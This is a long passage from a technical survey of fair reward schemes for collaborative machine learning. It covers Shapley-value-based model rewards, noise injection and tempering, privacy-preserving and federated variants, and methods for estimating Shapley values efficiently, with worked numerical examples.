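When ρ is 1, the mediator deliberately gives B and C models worth 7.5, although copying the model worth 10 would cost almost nothing. Group welfare is 25 when it could be 30. If the parties are hospitals, patients at the hospital with the least useful records get worse predictions, even though they had no say in how much data it collected.

Several researchers have raised versions of this objection. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a party with poor data cannot get a good model under the rule, however much it is willing to pay. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, observe that organisations with good data receive better models, which widens the gap. Those with fewer resources may then decide not to join, which leaves everyone with less data. Sim and colleagues (2024) list this problem among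 the ethical concerns about their own scheme and recommend a smaller ρ.

The defence of the rule is that a total of 30 may not be attainable. Suppose every participant gets the best available model whatever it contributes. If B holds back its data, it still gets a model trained by A and C, worth 9. It can then train that model further on its own records and may reach 10 without sharing anything. A and C can reason in the same way. If all three hold back, there is no joint model, and their own models are worth 6, 5 and 3, a total of 14. A total of 25 or 26 is a large gain over that. Under the rho-Shapley rule, a party that contributes nothing gets nothing, so B chooses between its own model, worth 5, and a joint one worth at least 7.5.

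This argument justifies withholding only as much as is needed to get parties to contribute. It is strong when sharing is burdensome and contributions are voluntary. If hospitals have a legal duty to share their records, or the mediator can verify that each has submitted all of its records, giving the smallest hospital a worse model serves no purpose. The argument is also weaker for the top contributor. A gets 10 at every ρ, so a higher ρ gives it a stronger reason to join only if it values having a better model than the others or is unsure whether it will be the top contributor.

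Other schemes reward contributions without permanently withholding model quality. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, described earlier, gives all parties the best model if they can afford it, and those that contribute less than average pay the others. *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches for parties that share their models' predictions instead of their data. Each party starts with a reward proportional to its contribution, as when ρ is 1, and can buy more. On a scale where the full set of joint predictions is worth 1, a party that made a quarter of the total contribution can pay 0.3 for additional predictions worth 0.4. The others divide the 0.3 in proportion to their contributions. This answers the objection for parties with money, but not for a poor clinic with few records.

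Lin and colleagues instead make smaller contributors wait longer for updates to a model that the parties keep training as new data arrives. In each round, a coordinator sends the latest model to randomly selected parties, and those that have contributed more are more likely to be selected. On average, a party selected in half of the rounds has a model that is one round old, while a party selected in a tenth of them has one that is nine rounds old. An adjustable coefficient can bring the selection probabilities closer together. Every party eventually reaches the same model quality, but larger contributors reach it sooner. A clinic that can wait therefore loses little, and the reward for contributing disappears once the model stops improving.

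Other researchers are still developing rewards that differ permanently in quality. *Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025), for example, gives each participant a version of a shared neural network whose width depends on that participant's contribution.

### Measuring contributions as ratios

Filter and colleagues keep the rho-Shapley formula but replace the Shapley value inside it with a ratio-based value. A party joining a coalition is scored on the proportional improvement in the coalition's value instead of the difference, so raising the value from 5 to 7 scores 7/5 − 1 = 0.4 instead of 2. A party that joins first scores 0, because a proportional improvement on zero is undefined. The ratio-based value is the party's average score over all orders of joining.

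In the running example, A joins first in two of the six orders and scores 0 in each. It scores 0.4 when it joins B, 9/3 − 1 = 2 when it joins C, and 10/8 − 1 = 0.25 in each of the two orders in which it joins last. A's average is therefore 2.9/6 = 0.48. The averages for B and C are 0.34 and 0.33. When ρ is 1, the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 7.1 and 6.7, compared with 10, 7.5 and 7.5 under the original rule. B and C now have a stronger reason to leave together, and the largest ρ that keeps the group stable falls from 0.78 to 0.65.

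Filter and colleagues motivate the change with two participants, one of whom raises a weak model's accuracy from 10 to 20 per cent while the other raises a strong model's from 90 to 92. They state that the additive Shapley value would reward the second participant more, but it would reward the first more, because the first adds 10 points and the second adds 2. The two methods would disagree about whether a rise from 10 to 15 per cent deserves more than one from 80 to 90. The additive value favours the second rise, which is larger in points, and the ratio-based value favours the first, which is larger in proportion.

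They also expect their value to give less credit for redundant data and to help weaker contributors. In their simulation with seven parties, the lowest-ranked ones got better models than under the original rule, but in the running example, B and C both get worse models. B also moves ahead of C, even though B's data overlaps heavily with A's, while C's data overlaps with nobody's. Most of B's score comes from a single comparison, where joining C raises the value from 3 to 8. Proportional improvements are largest when the starting value is small, so the rewards depend heavily on how the mediator measures the weakest coalitions. If C's data were worth 2 alone instead of 3, C's reward would fall from 6.7 to 4.4 under the ratio-based rule, and from 7.5 to 6.4 under the original.

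Ignoring what a party contributes when it joins first can also make the formula undefined or leave a party worse off than it would be alone. Suppose the only two parties hold identical data. Each scores 0 when it joins first, and 0 when it joins second because it adds nothing. Both averages are 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. If party 1's data is instead worth 8 and party 2's is a part of it worth 5, the formula is defined but gives party 2 nothing for any positive ρ, although party 2 would have 5 alone. Under the original rule, any ρ up to about 0.6 would give it at least 5.

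The ratio-based rule also fails strict monotonicity, contrary to Filter and colleagues' theorem. Suppose C's data becomes more useful to A, so the two together are worth 10 instead of 9, and nothing else changes. When ρ is 1, the original rule raises C's reward from 7.5 to 7.6, but the ratio-based rule lowers it from 6.75 to 6.57. The ratio-based rule also lowers C's reward at every other positive ρ. Filter and colleagues describe their version of F4 as slightly weaker because it applies only when the full group's value also rises, but C's reward still falls if that value rises from 10 to 10.1.

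The error is in the step of the proof that swaps two parties. In the additive version, a rise of 1 in the value of A and C together adds the same amount to the score of whichever joins second. With ratios, A's score for joining C rises by 1/3, because C's data alone is worth 3, but C's score for joining A rises by only 1/6. C's improvement therefore raises A's score more than C's, and C's reward depends on how its score compares with A's.

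Filter and colleagues conclude from their rule that the conditions do not single out the Shapley value. This is correct, although their example fails. Every ρ between 0 and 1 gives a different fair rule, and Sim and colleagues (2020) note that other measures of contribution could replace the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value, for instance, has the property required for the first step of their proof. In the three-party example, the Banzhaf values are also 4, 3 and 3, so the rewards would be the same, but in larger groups they can differ. Nobody has yet described all the rules that meet the conditions, and Filter and colleagues name this as an open problem.

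## Building models that are worth the reward decided

In the running example, B should receive a model worth 7.5 when ρ is 1. The mediator can easily train a model on B's data alone, worth 5, or on everyone's data, worth 10, but it needs one in between.

Sim and colleagues (2020) use all the other parties' records but make some of them less informative. The more obvious method, leaving some records out, requires finding a selection with the right value. If the other parties hold 300 records, there are 2 to the power of 300 possible selections, a number with 91 digits. What one record adds also depends on which others are already included, and there may be no selection with exactly the right value.

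### Noise injection

To build the model for party i, the mediator proceeds as follows:

1. It combines all the parties' records and leaves party i's own records unchanged.
2. It keeps the inputs of the other parties' records, such as age and weight, but plans to add random noise to their outputs, such as a measure of how far a disease has progressed. The noise is Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a variance of ηᵢ (eta).
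3. It calculates the information gain from this altered dataset, counting the noisy outputs as less reliable.
4. It adjusts ηᵢ until the information gain equals rᵢ, then draws the noise and trains the model.

With no noise, party i's model is worth v(N). As the noise variance grows without limit, the others' outputs become useless and the model's value falls toward v({i}). The value falls continuously, so a standard root-finding algorithm can find the variance for any value in between. In linear regression with known noise levels, information gain doesn't depend on the outputs, so the mediator can find the variance before drawing any noise.

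Take the earlier example in which hospitals repeatedly measure the same quantity. Suppose a large hospital has 200 measurements and two small ones have 100 each. A small hospital's own data is worth ½ log₂(101) = 3.33 bits, and all 400 measurements are worth 4.32. With ρ at 0.3, the reward rule gives each small hospital a model worth about 4 bits. If η is in units of one measurement's variance, each noisy measurement counts as 1/(1 + η) of a clean one, so the mediator has to solve

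½ log₂(1 + 100 + 300/(1 + η)) = 4.

The solution is η = 0.94. The others' 300 noisy measurements then provide as much information as 155 clean ones.

The mediator adds no noise to party i's own records, because the party could otherwise train the model further on the originals and raise its value above rᵢ. Leaving these records unchanged also means that noise injection cannot produce a model worth less than v({i}), so the mediator has to choose a ρ that satisfies individual rationality.

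### The 2020 experiments

Sim and colleagues (2020) first tried the method on the Friedman function, a standard artificial regression problem. Three parties had 250 data points each. Party 1's data covered the full range of one input, party 2's only the lower half, and party 3's only the upper half. The table gives their Shapley values and their rewards as a percentage of v(N).

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 |
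|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 34.57 | 29.24 | 30.78 |
| Reward when ρ is 1 | 100% | 85% | 89% |
| Reward when ρ is 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 94% |

When ρ was 1, every party did better than it could alone, but parties 2 and 3 would have done better still by leaving to work together, because their data covered different halves of the range. A lower ρ removed that incentive and improved the predictions of parties 2 and 3 on 800 test points, so the extra information was useful in practice.

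They then used two real datasets, on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients and on house values in California. To create three parties, they partly sorted the training records by one input and cut them into consecutive blocks of random size. If the input is age, this resembles hospitals whose patients differ in age. For the housing data, they trained a neural network on 60 per cent of the records, which they treated as public, and used the parties' data to retrain only its last layer. They divided 1,600 further records among the parties, few enough that no party could train a good model alone.

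Most parties' predictions improved. But in roughly 15 per cent of cases on the diabetes and housing data, the model a party received predicted worse than one trained on its own data, although its information gain was higher. Part of this may be chance, but the way they scored predictions suggests another cause. If a model predicts μ with variance σ² and the true outcome is y, its penalty is

½ ( log(2πσ²) + (μ − y)² / σ² ).

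More information lowers the model's predictive variance σ², which reduces the first term but magnifies any remaining error in the second. A prediction that is off by 1 has a penalty of 1.42 if the variance is 1, and 2.23 if it is 0.25.

In a test with ten parties and ρ set to 0.5, again on Friedman data, most parties received models that predicted almost as well as the best one. A fraction of the data, or a noisier version of it, was apparently enough to predict that well. Sim and colleagues suggest a larger ρ in such cases if the rewards are to differ noticeably.

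The experiments are good evidence that the method works for small regression problems. However, every experiment split one dataset among the parties, so none included the differences in equipment and record-keeping that would exist between real hospitals.

### Rewards that protect privacy

Noise injection requires the parties to give the mediator their raw data. Sim and colleagues (2024) avoid this for models that depend on the data only through summary figures called sufficient statistics. In the measurement example, these are the number of measurements and their sum. Each party calculates its summary, adds noise, and sends the mediator the noisy summary, the number of records and the distribution of the noise.

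The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any single record only slightly changes the distribution of what the party sends. Each party chooses its own privacy level, ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means stronger protection and more noise, with the variance of the noise inversely proportional to ε.

If stronger privacy did not reduce a party's reward, every party might ask for the maximum, and the joint model would be poor. The mediator therefore values each coalition by how far its noisy summaries move the model's parameters from the prior. On average, this measure equals the information gain, so a party that adds more noise can expect a lower Shapley value and a worse model.

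Sim and colleagues tested this with three parties on artificial data, the California housing data and a dataset for diagnosing diabetes. They varied one party's ε from 0.004 to 12.5 and fixed the other two at 0.2. As ε increased and the party's protection weakened, its Shapley value and reward rose, until it became the most valuable contributor. Even with strong protection, the model it received as a reward predicted much better than one trained on its own noisy summary.

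That comparison is right for a hospital that would also need to protect a model it trained alone, for instance because its doctors could otherwise infer facts about individual patients. A hospital that would train alone on its exact records is not guaranteed to gain from collaborating. If the other parties choose very strong privacy, its exact data alone may be worth more than everyone's noisy summaries combined.

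### Tempering instead of noise

The same work compares two ways to produce the weaker models. One is to add more noise to the summaries. The result then depends on the random draw, and the measured value can rise as the noise increases, because an unusual draw can move the parameters far from the prior. This makes the search for the right variance unreliable.

The alternative, likelihood tempering, reduces the weight of the data without adding noise:

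q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × p(D | θ)^κ.

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(D | θ) is the probability of the data given the parameters, and κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1. The data has no effect on the model when κ is 0 and its full effect when κ is 1. Lowering κ always lowers the model's value, so the mediator can easily find the right κ. On all three datasets, tempered models predicted better and varied less in quality than noisy models of the same value.

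*Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tempers only the other parties' data and gives the recipient's own data full weight. The model's value then ranges from v({i}) to v(N), as with noise injection. In the measurement example, κ = 0.52 gives a small hospital its 4 bits. The table compares this model with the alternatives by the expected squared error of each model's best estimate.

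| Model for a small hospital | Information gain | Error relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 3.33 | 3.97 |
| Noise injection | 4.00 | 1.57 |
| Tempering | 4.00 | 1.11 |
| All data, full weight | 4.32 | 1.00 |

Noise injection and tempering give models with the same stated uncertainty, but noise destroys information, while tempering mainly makes the model less confident than it should be. The tempered model's best estimate is therefore almost as good as the full model's. This helps explain why tempered models predict better than noise-injected ones, but it also means a hospital that only needs a best estimate loses very little by contributing less.

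In this example, the hospital could undo the tempering. It knows the prior and its own data, so it can subtract them from the model and see that the others' data counts as 155 measurements. If it also knows that the others supplied 300, it can work out κ and restore the full weight. Sim and colleagues (2024) hand out only random samples of the parameters, which makes the calculation less precise, but a recipient with enough samples could still estimate what it needs. Tempering therefore suits parties that mainly want good predictions, while noise is safer if they might try to recover what the mediator has withheld.

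### Rewarding early joiners

Chen and colleagues use tempering in a scheme for parties that join at different times. Hospitals, for example, may need months to standardise their records or obtain patients' consent, and those that join first take more risk and encourage the others. Dividing each Shapley value by how late the party joined would favour early parties, but it can violate individual rationality. Suppose two parties have data worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so their Shapley values are both 0.5. If party 2 joins in period 0 and party 1 in period 4, the fifth period, dividing party 1's share by 5 leaves it 0.1, half of what its data is worth alone.

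Chen and colleagues propose two other rules:

- **Averaging over time.** The mediator calculates Shapley values in each period among the parties that have already joined, and counts the rest as working alone. A party's reward is a weighted average over the periods. The weight of period t is proportional to β^t, so a small β emphasises the early periods.
- **Discounting joint gains.** The earlier proof that the Shapley value is unique split v into a term for each coalition. Here the mediator multiplies each term for two or more parties by e^(−γt), where t is when the last of them joined. A larger γ penalises lateness more.

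Under both rules, a party never gains by joining later, and it loses by doing so if its data and some earlier joiners' data are worth more together than separately. The mediator then scales the rewards up so that, if everyone joins at once, at least one party gets the best model.

The penalty also lowers the rewards of parties that were on time. In the two-party example with β = 1, each party gets 0.2 for four periods and 0.5 for the fifth, an average of 0.26, which scaling raises to 0.52. Party 2 joined at the start but gets no more than party 1, and neither gets the model worth 1 that the mediator could copy for both. Discounting joint gains also gives them equal rewards. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect on Friedman data, where one party's delay lowered all three rewards. They explain that the other parties benefited from the late party's data for a shorter time, but that is a weak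 reason to withhold the final model from a party that could not have prevented the delay.

The rules do distinguish early from late joiners in larger groups. In the Friedman test, party 1 had slightly better data than party 2 but got a worse model if it joined in period 3 or later, both under the first rule with β = 1 and under the second with γ = 0.5. Party 3 had much less valuable data and got a worse model than party 1 however late party 1 joined.

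The proofs require that separate coalitions never lose value by merging, a condition that fails when their data overlap. Chen and colleagues solve this by valuing a coalition at what the full group would lose without it. In the running example, A, B and C are then valued individually at 2, 1 and 3, and their Shapley values are still 4, 3 and 3. Individual rationality now guarantees A only 2, although A could reach 6 alone. Giving A's own data full weight in A's model restores the usual guarantee.

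### Artificial records as the reward

Tay and colleagues reward each party with artificial records, on which it can train whatever model it likes. A finished model would limit the party to one task and one design. The mediator first produces a large stock of these records. It values a dataset by its size and by how closely its distribution matches that of all the real and artificial records combined.

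To deliver a reward of rᵢ, the mediator adds artificial records to party i's own data one at a time until the value of the combined data reaches rᵢ. It chooses the records at random but favours those that would raise the value most. The more strongly it favours them, the fewer records the party receives and the more those records differ from its own. In the experiments, about 76 per cent of the added records increased the value.

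Tay and colleagues used five parties and three real datasets to test whether larger contributors got more accurate classifiers. When each party specialised in different classes, the correlation between accuracy and Shapley value was 0.523 for credit card transactions, 0.459 for handwritten digits and 0.174 for photographs of objects. When some parties had broader data than others, the correlations were 0.791, 0.338 and 0.835. All six are positive, but with only five parties, a correlation of 0.174 is very weak evidence that larger contributors did better.

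### Rewards during federated learning

In federated learning, a server repeatedly combines the parties' model updates and normally returns the same improved model to everyone. Adding noise to the final model would achieve little, because the parties have already received good versions during training. *Incentive-Aware Federated Learning with Training-Time Model Rewards* (Wu, Amiri and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes giving each party its own version from the start.

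In each round, a party's model improves by the average of its own update and a random selection of the others' updates. The fraction of the others' updates that it receives is

(contribution / ceiling)^(1 − s),

up to a maximum of 1. The parties can measure contribution as they like, for example by how often each takes part. The sharing coefficient, s, lies between 0 and 1, and 1 − s plays the same role as ρ. With 50 parties, one that contributes a quarter of the ceiling receives updates from 13 of the other 49 when s is 0, and from 25 when s is 0.5.

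The ceiling is a fixed number, not the highest actual contribution. If parties only had to match the top contributor, they could all contribute very little and still get full rewards. However, a party gains nothing by contributing more than the ceiling.

A further problem is that parties with separate versions calculate their updates from different models, so the worst models produce poor updates that also harm the best ones. To prevent these errors from building up, Wu and colleagues give each party a small chance in each round of receiving a common reference model. Under their assumptions, every party's model eventually approaches the best one, but larger contributors have better models in the meantime.

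They compared the method with four others in 29 settings, each with 50 simulated parties, and measured the share of parties whose model was at least as accurate as one trained alone. The method had the highest share, or tied for it, in 24 settings, and the share was 100 per cent in 17 of those. It did much worse when each party had only three of ten types of photograph. There, 46 per cent of parties matched or beat the models they trained alone, although no other method exceeded 2 per cent.

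The reference model weakens the incentive to contribute. In one test, the correlation between a party's final accuracy and the accuracy it could reach alone fell from 0.88 to 0.61 when the probability of receiving the reference model rose from zero to 1 per cent per round. A party that contributed almost nothing would occasionally receive a good model, which then deteriorated as poor updates arrived, but the party could save a copy first. Over 1,000 rounds, it would receive about ten reference models, so the scheme delays the party's reward more than it reduces it.

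### Sharing predictions only

Some companies will share neither data nor updates. In the scheme by Hu and colleagues, each party applies its private model to a public set of records and sends only the predictions. The host then averages the predictions for each record, using weights that depend on the combination method it has chosen.

The value of a coalition is the total weight of its members' predictions, averaged over the records. Because these values add up, a party's Shapley value is its own average weight, and the host can calculate it without training any models. However, the calculation ignores overlap, so if three parties have equal weight and two of them submit identical predictions, each of the three still gets a third of the total.

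The reward is a random selection of the public records with the combined predictions attached. If there are 10,000 records, a party owed 0.65 of the full set gets 6,500 predictions. It then trains its model further on a mixture of these and its own data. The theory guarantees only that the model will get worse by no more than a certain margin, which depends on the quality of the combined predictions and on how far the party's data differs from the public records. Hu and colleagues state that models consistently improved in practice, but give no figures.

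### When recipients share or combine their models

All these schemes value each party's reward separately, but recipients can exchange rewards once they have them. In the running example, A gets the model worth 10 and could give or sell a copy to B, whose own model is worth 7.5. If A does not compete with B, it loses nothing by doing so. B has less reason to contribute good data if it expects to get a copy.

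Recipients can also combine weaker rewards into a better one. In the measurement example with noise injection, the two small hospitals each have a model worth 4 bits. If the mediator drew the noise separately for each model, the hospitals can pool their own measurements and average out part of the noise on the large hospital's data. This gives them a model worth about 4.16 bits, which recovers half of what the mediator withheld. In Hu and colleagues' scheme, two parties that each receive a random 65 per cent of the predictions together hold about 88 per cent of them.

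Reusing the same random draw for every recipient, scaled to suit each reward, would be worse, because two parties with different amounts of the same noise could compare their versions and cancel it completely. The mediator should instead start with the best version and make each lower reward by adding further noise to the one above it. A party with a stronger version then learns nothing more about the other parties' data from seeing a weaker one. Similarly, the mediator can make each smaller set of predictions or artificial records a subset of the next larger one.

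Layers do not stop the top contributor from passing on its model. The agreement can forbid this, or the mediator can keep the models on its own servers and only answer queries. In the second case, the mediator would also need to limit queries, because a party can improve its own model by training on another model's predictions, which Hu and colleagues' scheme relies on.

### When a more valuable model predicts worse

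A mediator can deliver exactly the promised information gain and still give a party a worse model, as happened in 15 per cent of cases in the 2020 experiments. Using accuracy as the measure does not fully solve the problem. In a test on handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues based the rewards on accuracy and trained each party's model on a selection of the pooled data. The rewards fell steadily as one party joined later, but the quality of that party's predictions did not fall as steadily. They attribute this to randomness in training and to the difficulty of finding a selection with exactly the right value.

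The choice of measure also affects who gets the weaker models. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that schemes based on overall performance penalise parties whose data merely differs from the majority's. A hospital that treats an unusual group of patients may add little to average accuracy and so receive a poor model, although its patients may have the most to gain from a good one. Such a hospital does better under information gain, because unusual inputs tend to be informative, but this measure can also reward inputs that are unusual only because someone recorded them wrongly.

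Before handing over a model, the mediator should therefore test it on records from the recipient's patients that were kept out of training, and compare it with a model trained only on the recipient's data. If several parties' rewards fail this test, the mediator should first check the type of model, since an unsuitable type caused many more failures in the 2020 diabetes experiment. If only one party's reward fails, that party can keep using its own model, but it has gained nothing from sharing its data.

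## Computing the shares by training on coalitions

The mediator first needs the Shapley values, whether the rewards are money or models. If v is the score of a trained model, each additional party doubles the number of models to train.

### Training on every coalition

An exact calculation trains a model on every coalition except the empty one, so n parties require 2ⁿ − 1 runs. That is 7 runs for three parties, 1,023 for ten and about a million for twenty. If a run takes ten minutes, one computer needs about a week for ten parties and about 20 years for twenty. The runs are independent, so ten computers could finish the ten-party job in about 17 hours.

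### Sampling orders of joining

For larger groups, the mediator can average over a random sample of the orders in which the parties could join. This is permutation sampling:

1. Draw an order at random, with every order equally likely.
2. Train a model on the first party's data, then on the first two parties' data, and so on until everyone has joined.
3. Credit each party with the rise in the score when it joined.
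4. Repeat for m orders and average each party's credits.

If the mediator in the running example draws the orders ABC, ACB and BAC, A adds 6, 6 and 2, so its estimated share is the average, 4.67, instead of the exact 4. B's estimate is 2.33 instead of 3, and C's is 3, which is correct. The estimates add up to 10 because the contributions in every order add up to 10, so a correct total is no evidence that the shares are accurate.

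Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to be from the true mean. If a party's marginal contributions lie in a range of width R, then

P( |estimate − φᵢ| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε² / R²).

The probability that at least one of n estimates is off by ε or more is at most n times as large. Setting 2n exp(−2mε²/R²) ≤ δ and solving for m gives

m ≥ R² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²).

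With ten parties whose contributions lie between 0 and 1, the mediator needs about 30,000 orders to be 95 per cent sure that no share is off by more than 0.01. Each order requires at most nine new training runs, since the model trained on everyone's data is the same for every order, so the total could reach 270,000. Training on every coalition takes 1,023 runs and leaves no sampling error. Even 100 orders include about 480 different coalitions on average, nearly half the number needed for an exact answer.

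With fifty parties, enumeration is impossible, and meeting the guarantee with an error of 0.05 still requires about 1,500 orders, or up to 74,000 runs. If the pooled data is worth 1, that error is more than twice the average share of 0.02, so the tolerance has to shrink as the group grows. Jia and colleagues bound the combined error, the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Keeping that below ε takes n times as many orders as keeping each share's error below ε, so the number of runs grows as n² log n.

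A narrower range R lowers the bound a great deal, because the bound depends on R². With diminishing returns, a party's contributions lie between what it adds when it joins last and what it adds when it joins first. The mediator can find these limits for all the parties with 2n + 1 training runs. If the widest range is 0.2 instead of 1, the bound falls from 30,000 orders to 1,200.

### Getting more from each run

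Truncation saves runs at the end of each order. Once the score is within a tolerance of v(N), the mediator stops training and credits the remaining parties with zero. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by resampling the test records and measuring how much the score varies. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 records, their truncated estimates correlated with the exact values at 0.984 to 0.995.

Truncation saves computation but biases the shares. In the running example, a tolerance of 1 means stopping after A and C have reached 9, so B gets 0 instead of 1 in two of the six orders. Its share falls from 3 to 2.67, however many orders the mediator samples. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) states that the tolerance limits this bias, which is true if the value function is monotone. Otherwise, a harmful dataset can lower the score of an almost complete coalition by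 more than the tolerance, and truncation would miss this drop. Truncation also saves little when there are few parties.

Stratified sampling estimates a party's average contribution for each coalition size, then averages across sizes. A always adds 6 when it joins first and 2 when it joins last, so only its contribution in second place varies. With one measurement for each position, the typical error in A's share is 0.67, compared with 1.15 for three random orders. However, each measurement can require two training runs and gives a contribution for only one party, while a full order gives one for every party. According to *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026), Castro and colleagues later refined the method by optimizing how many samples to take at each size.

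Pairing, in which the mediator uses each order it draws and also its reverse, is simpler and often more effective. In the running example, the order A, B, C gives the three parties 6, 1 and 3, and the order C, B, A gives them 2, 5 and 3, so their averages are the exact shares of 4, 3 and 3. Any other order and its reverse give the same averages, because the overlap involves only two parties and each comes before the other in one of the two orders.

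Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing also helps in more complicated games. The Shapley value depends only on the differences between coalitions and their complements, the parties left out:

φᵢ = Σ ( (|S| − 1)! × (n − |S|)! / n! ) × ( v(S) − v(N \ S) ),

where the sum runs over the coalitions S that include i. Anything that raises the scores of a coalition and its complement equally has no effect on the shares. Sampling the two together cancels this irrelevant variation, which would otherwise add to the error.

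### Group testing

In permutation sampling, a coalition's score affects the estimates of only two parties, the last to join and the next. Jia and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses each score to compare many pairs of parties. They adapted it from group testing, a way to find defective items by testing them in batches.

The mediator draws a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n − k), picks a random coalition of that size and trains one model. To compare parties i and j, it counts the score as positive if the coalition includes only i, as negative if it includes only j, and as zero otherwise. The average of these numbers, multiplied by

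Z = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

is an estimate of φᵢ − φⱼ. With three parties, Z is 3 and the six coalitions of one or two parties are equally likely. The expected result for A and B is 3 × (6 − 5 + 9 − 8)/6 = 1, the true difference between their shares. The mediator then looks for shares that match the estimated differences and add up to v(N).

For a given combined error, the number of runs grows as n(log n)² instead of n² log n. *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists a much lower growth rate, √n (log n)², which does not match the bound from Jia and colleagues.

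*A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) revises both the analysis and the algorithm. The original method estimates the difference in share for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parties, and several sets of shares may fit those estimates. The revised method adds an imaginary party with no data, whose Shapley value is zero. Each real party's share is then its difference from the imaginary party, so n comparisons are enough. The tighter analysis reduces the required number of runs by a factor of at least 8, and the new design roughly halves it again.

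Even so, the advantage appears only in large groups. For scores between 0 and 1, a combined error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the revised bound requires about 137,000 runs for ten parties, while permutation sampling needs at most 108,000. With a hundred parties, the figures are 3.2 million and 16 million. A coalition helps to compare two parties only if it contains exactly one of them, which is true of about a third of coalitions with ten parties and 13 per cent with a thousand. Wang and Jia add that several later studies found no clear benefit in practice, because permutation sampling measures marginal contributions directly, and these vary less than whole scores.

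### Fitting a cheap model to the scores

The best recent estimators train models on some of the coalitions and use the scores to fit a surrogate, a simple formula that predicts the score of any coalition. The mediator can calculate the surrogate's Shapley values exactly. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) then correct for the surrogate's errors by sampling:

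φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f),

where f is the surrogate. In the running example, a surrogate that simply adds 4 for A, 3 for B and 3 for C is never wrong by more than 2, while the scores themselves go up to 10. Sampling the smaller numbers gives a smaller error. In tests on eight datasets, this method, Regression MSR, had an error up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling. Its most accurate version uses decision trees and needs enough scores to fit them well.

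Fumagalli and colleagues combine a surrogate with pairing in a method called OddSHAP. With about 100 evaluations per player, it ranked best on average among eleven methods across eight problems. On one problem with 30 players, its mean squared error was 26 times lower than that of permutation sampling.

Most of this evidence comes from feature attribution, where the players are the inputs to a finished model and scoring a coalition requires no training. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem much closer to data sharing. Each of the 50 US states supplied the records of 500 people, and the task was to predict which residents of Pennsylvania earned more than $50,000. The paper's method, EASE, uses a fifth of its runs to find which coalition sizes the surrogate predicts badly, then samples those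 sizes more often. It had the lowest error for most budgets up to 200 runs per state, or 10,000 in total.

When each training run takes a great deal of computation, *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions one at a time. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested coalitions from those of similar ones and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then trains on the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the shares. The method did better than its competitors when only a few runs were allowed. It also gives a margin of error for each share, though the margin is only as reliable as the statistical model.

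| Method | Cost in training runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every coalition | 2ⁿ − 1 | The cost doubles with each party |
| Permutation sampling | At most m(n − 1) + 1 for m orders | Halving the error takes four times as many orders |
| Truncation | Fewer, depending on the tolerance | Ignores contributions to nearly complete coalitions |
| Stratified sampling | Up to 2 per measured contribution | Each measurement serves one party |
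| Group testing | 1 per sampled coalition | Many coalitions are useless for a given comparison |
| Regression MSR | 10 to 640 per player in tests | Depends on how well the surrogate fits |
| OddSHAP | About 100 per player in tests | Mostly tested on feature attribution |
| EASE | Up to 200 per player in tests | Spends part of the budget on a pilot |
| ShaplEIG | A small budget, one run at a time | Margins of error depend on the statistical model |

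At 100 runs per party, a ten-party project would need 1,000 runs, almost as many as the exact calculation. These methods are therefore most useful with more than about a dozen parties, or when even 1,000 runs are too many.

### What estimation error does to fairness

Suppose two hospitals hold identical data worth 10, and nobody else takes part. Each should get 5. In any one order, the hospital that joins first gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If each share is estimated by averaging over ten random orders, the two estimates have only a 25 per cent chance of being equal. After a hundred orders, the typical gap is still 1. Pairing each order with its reverse removes the gap here, but not always when other parties take part.

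Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, found such gaps when they duplicated 50 training examples and estimated the values of all 100. They therefore define a weaker form of fairness, in which each party has a tolerance of ε₁|φᵢ| + ε₂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates must meet all of these conditions:

- A party whose true share is zero gets an estimate within ε₂ of zero.
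- Two parties with equal true shares get estimates that differ by no more than the sum of their tolerances.
- A party whose data is more useful than another's does not fall below it by more than that sum.

All three hold if every estimate is within its own tolerance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an estimate falls outside its tolerance is at most its variance divided by the square of the tolerance. Zhou and colleagues define a fidelity score, (|φᵢ| + ε₂/ε₁)² / variance, and show that all three hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ = n/(ε₁² × the lowest score). With ε₁ and ε₂ both 0.05, the running example needs 6,000 random orders for 95 per cent confidence. This bound is very loose, and about 400 orders would be enough in practice, but calculating the shares exactly takes only seven training runs.

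The lowest score determines the guarantee, so their algorithm next measures a contribution by the party with the lowest score. C always adds 3, so measuring its contribution again would be useless, while B's estimate needs the most improvement. They tested the algorithm on hotel reviews divided among ten parties, with 1,300 measured contributions. Permutation sampling had an average error of only 3.5 per cent, but it put an average of 6.6 of the 45 pairs of parties in the wrong order. Versions of the new algorithm reduced that average to between 1.4 and 2.4 pairs. But ten parties form only 1,023 coalitions, and training once on each would have put every pair in the right order.

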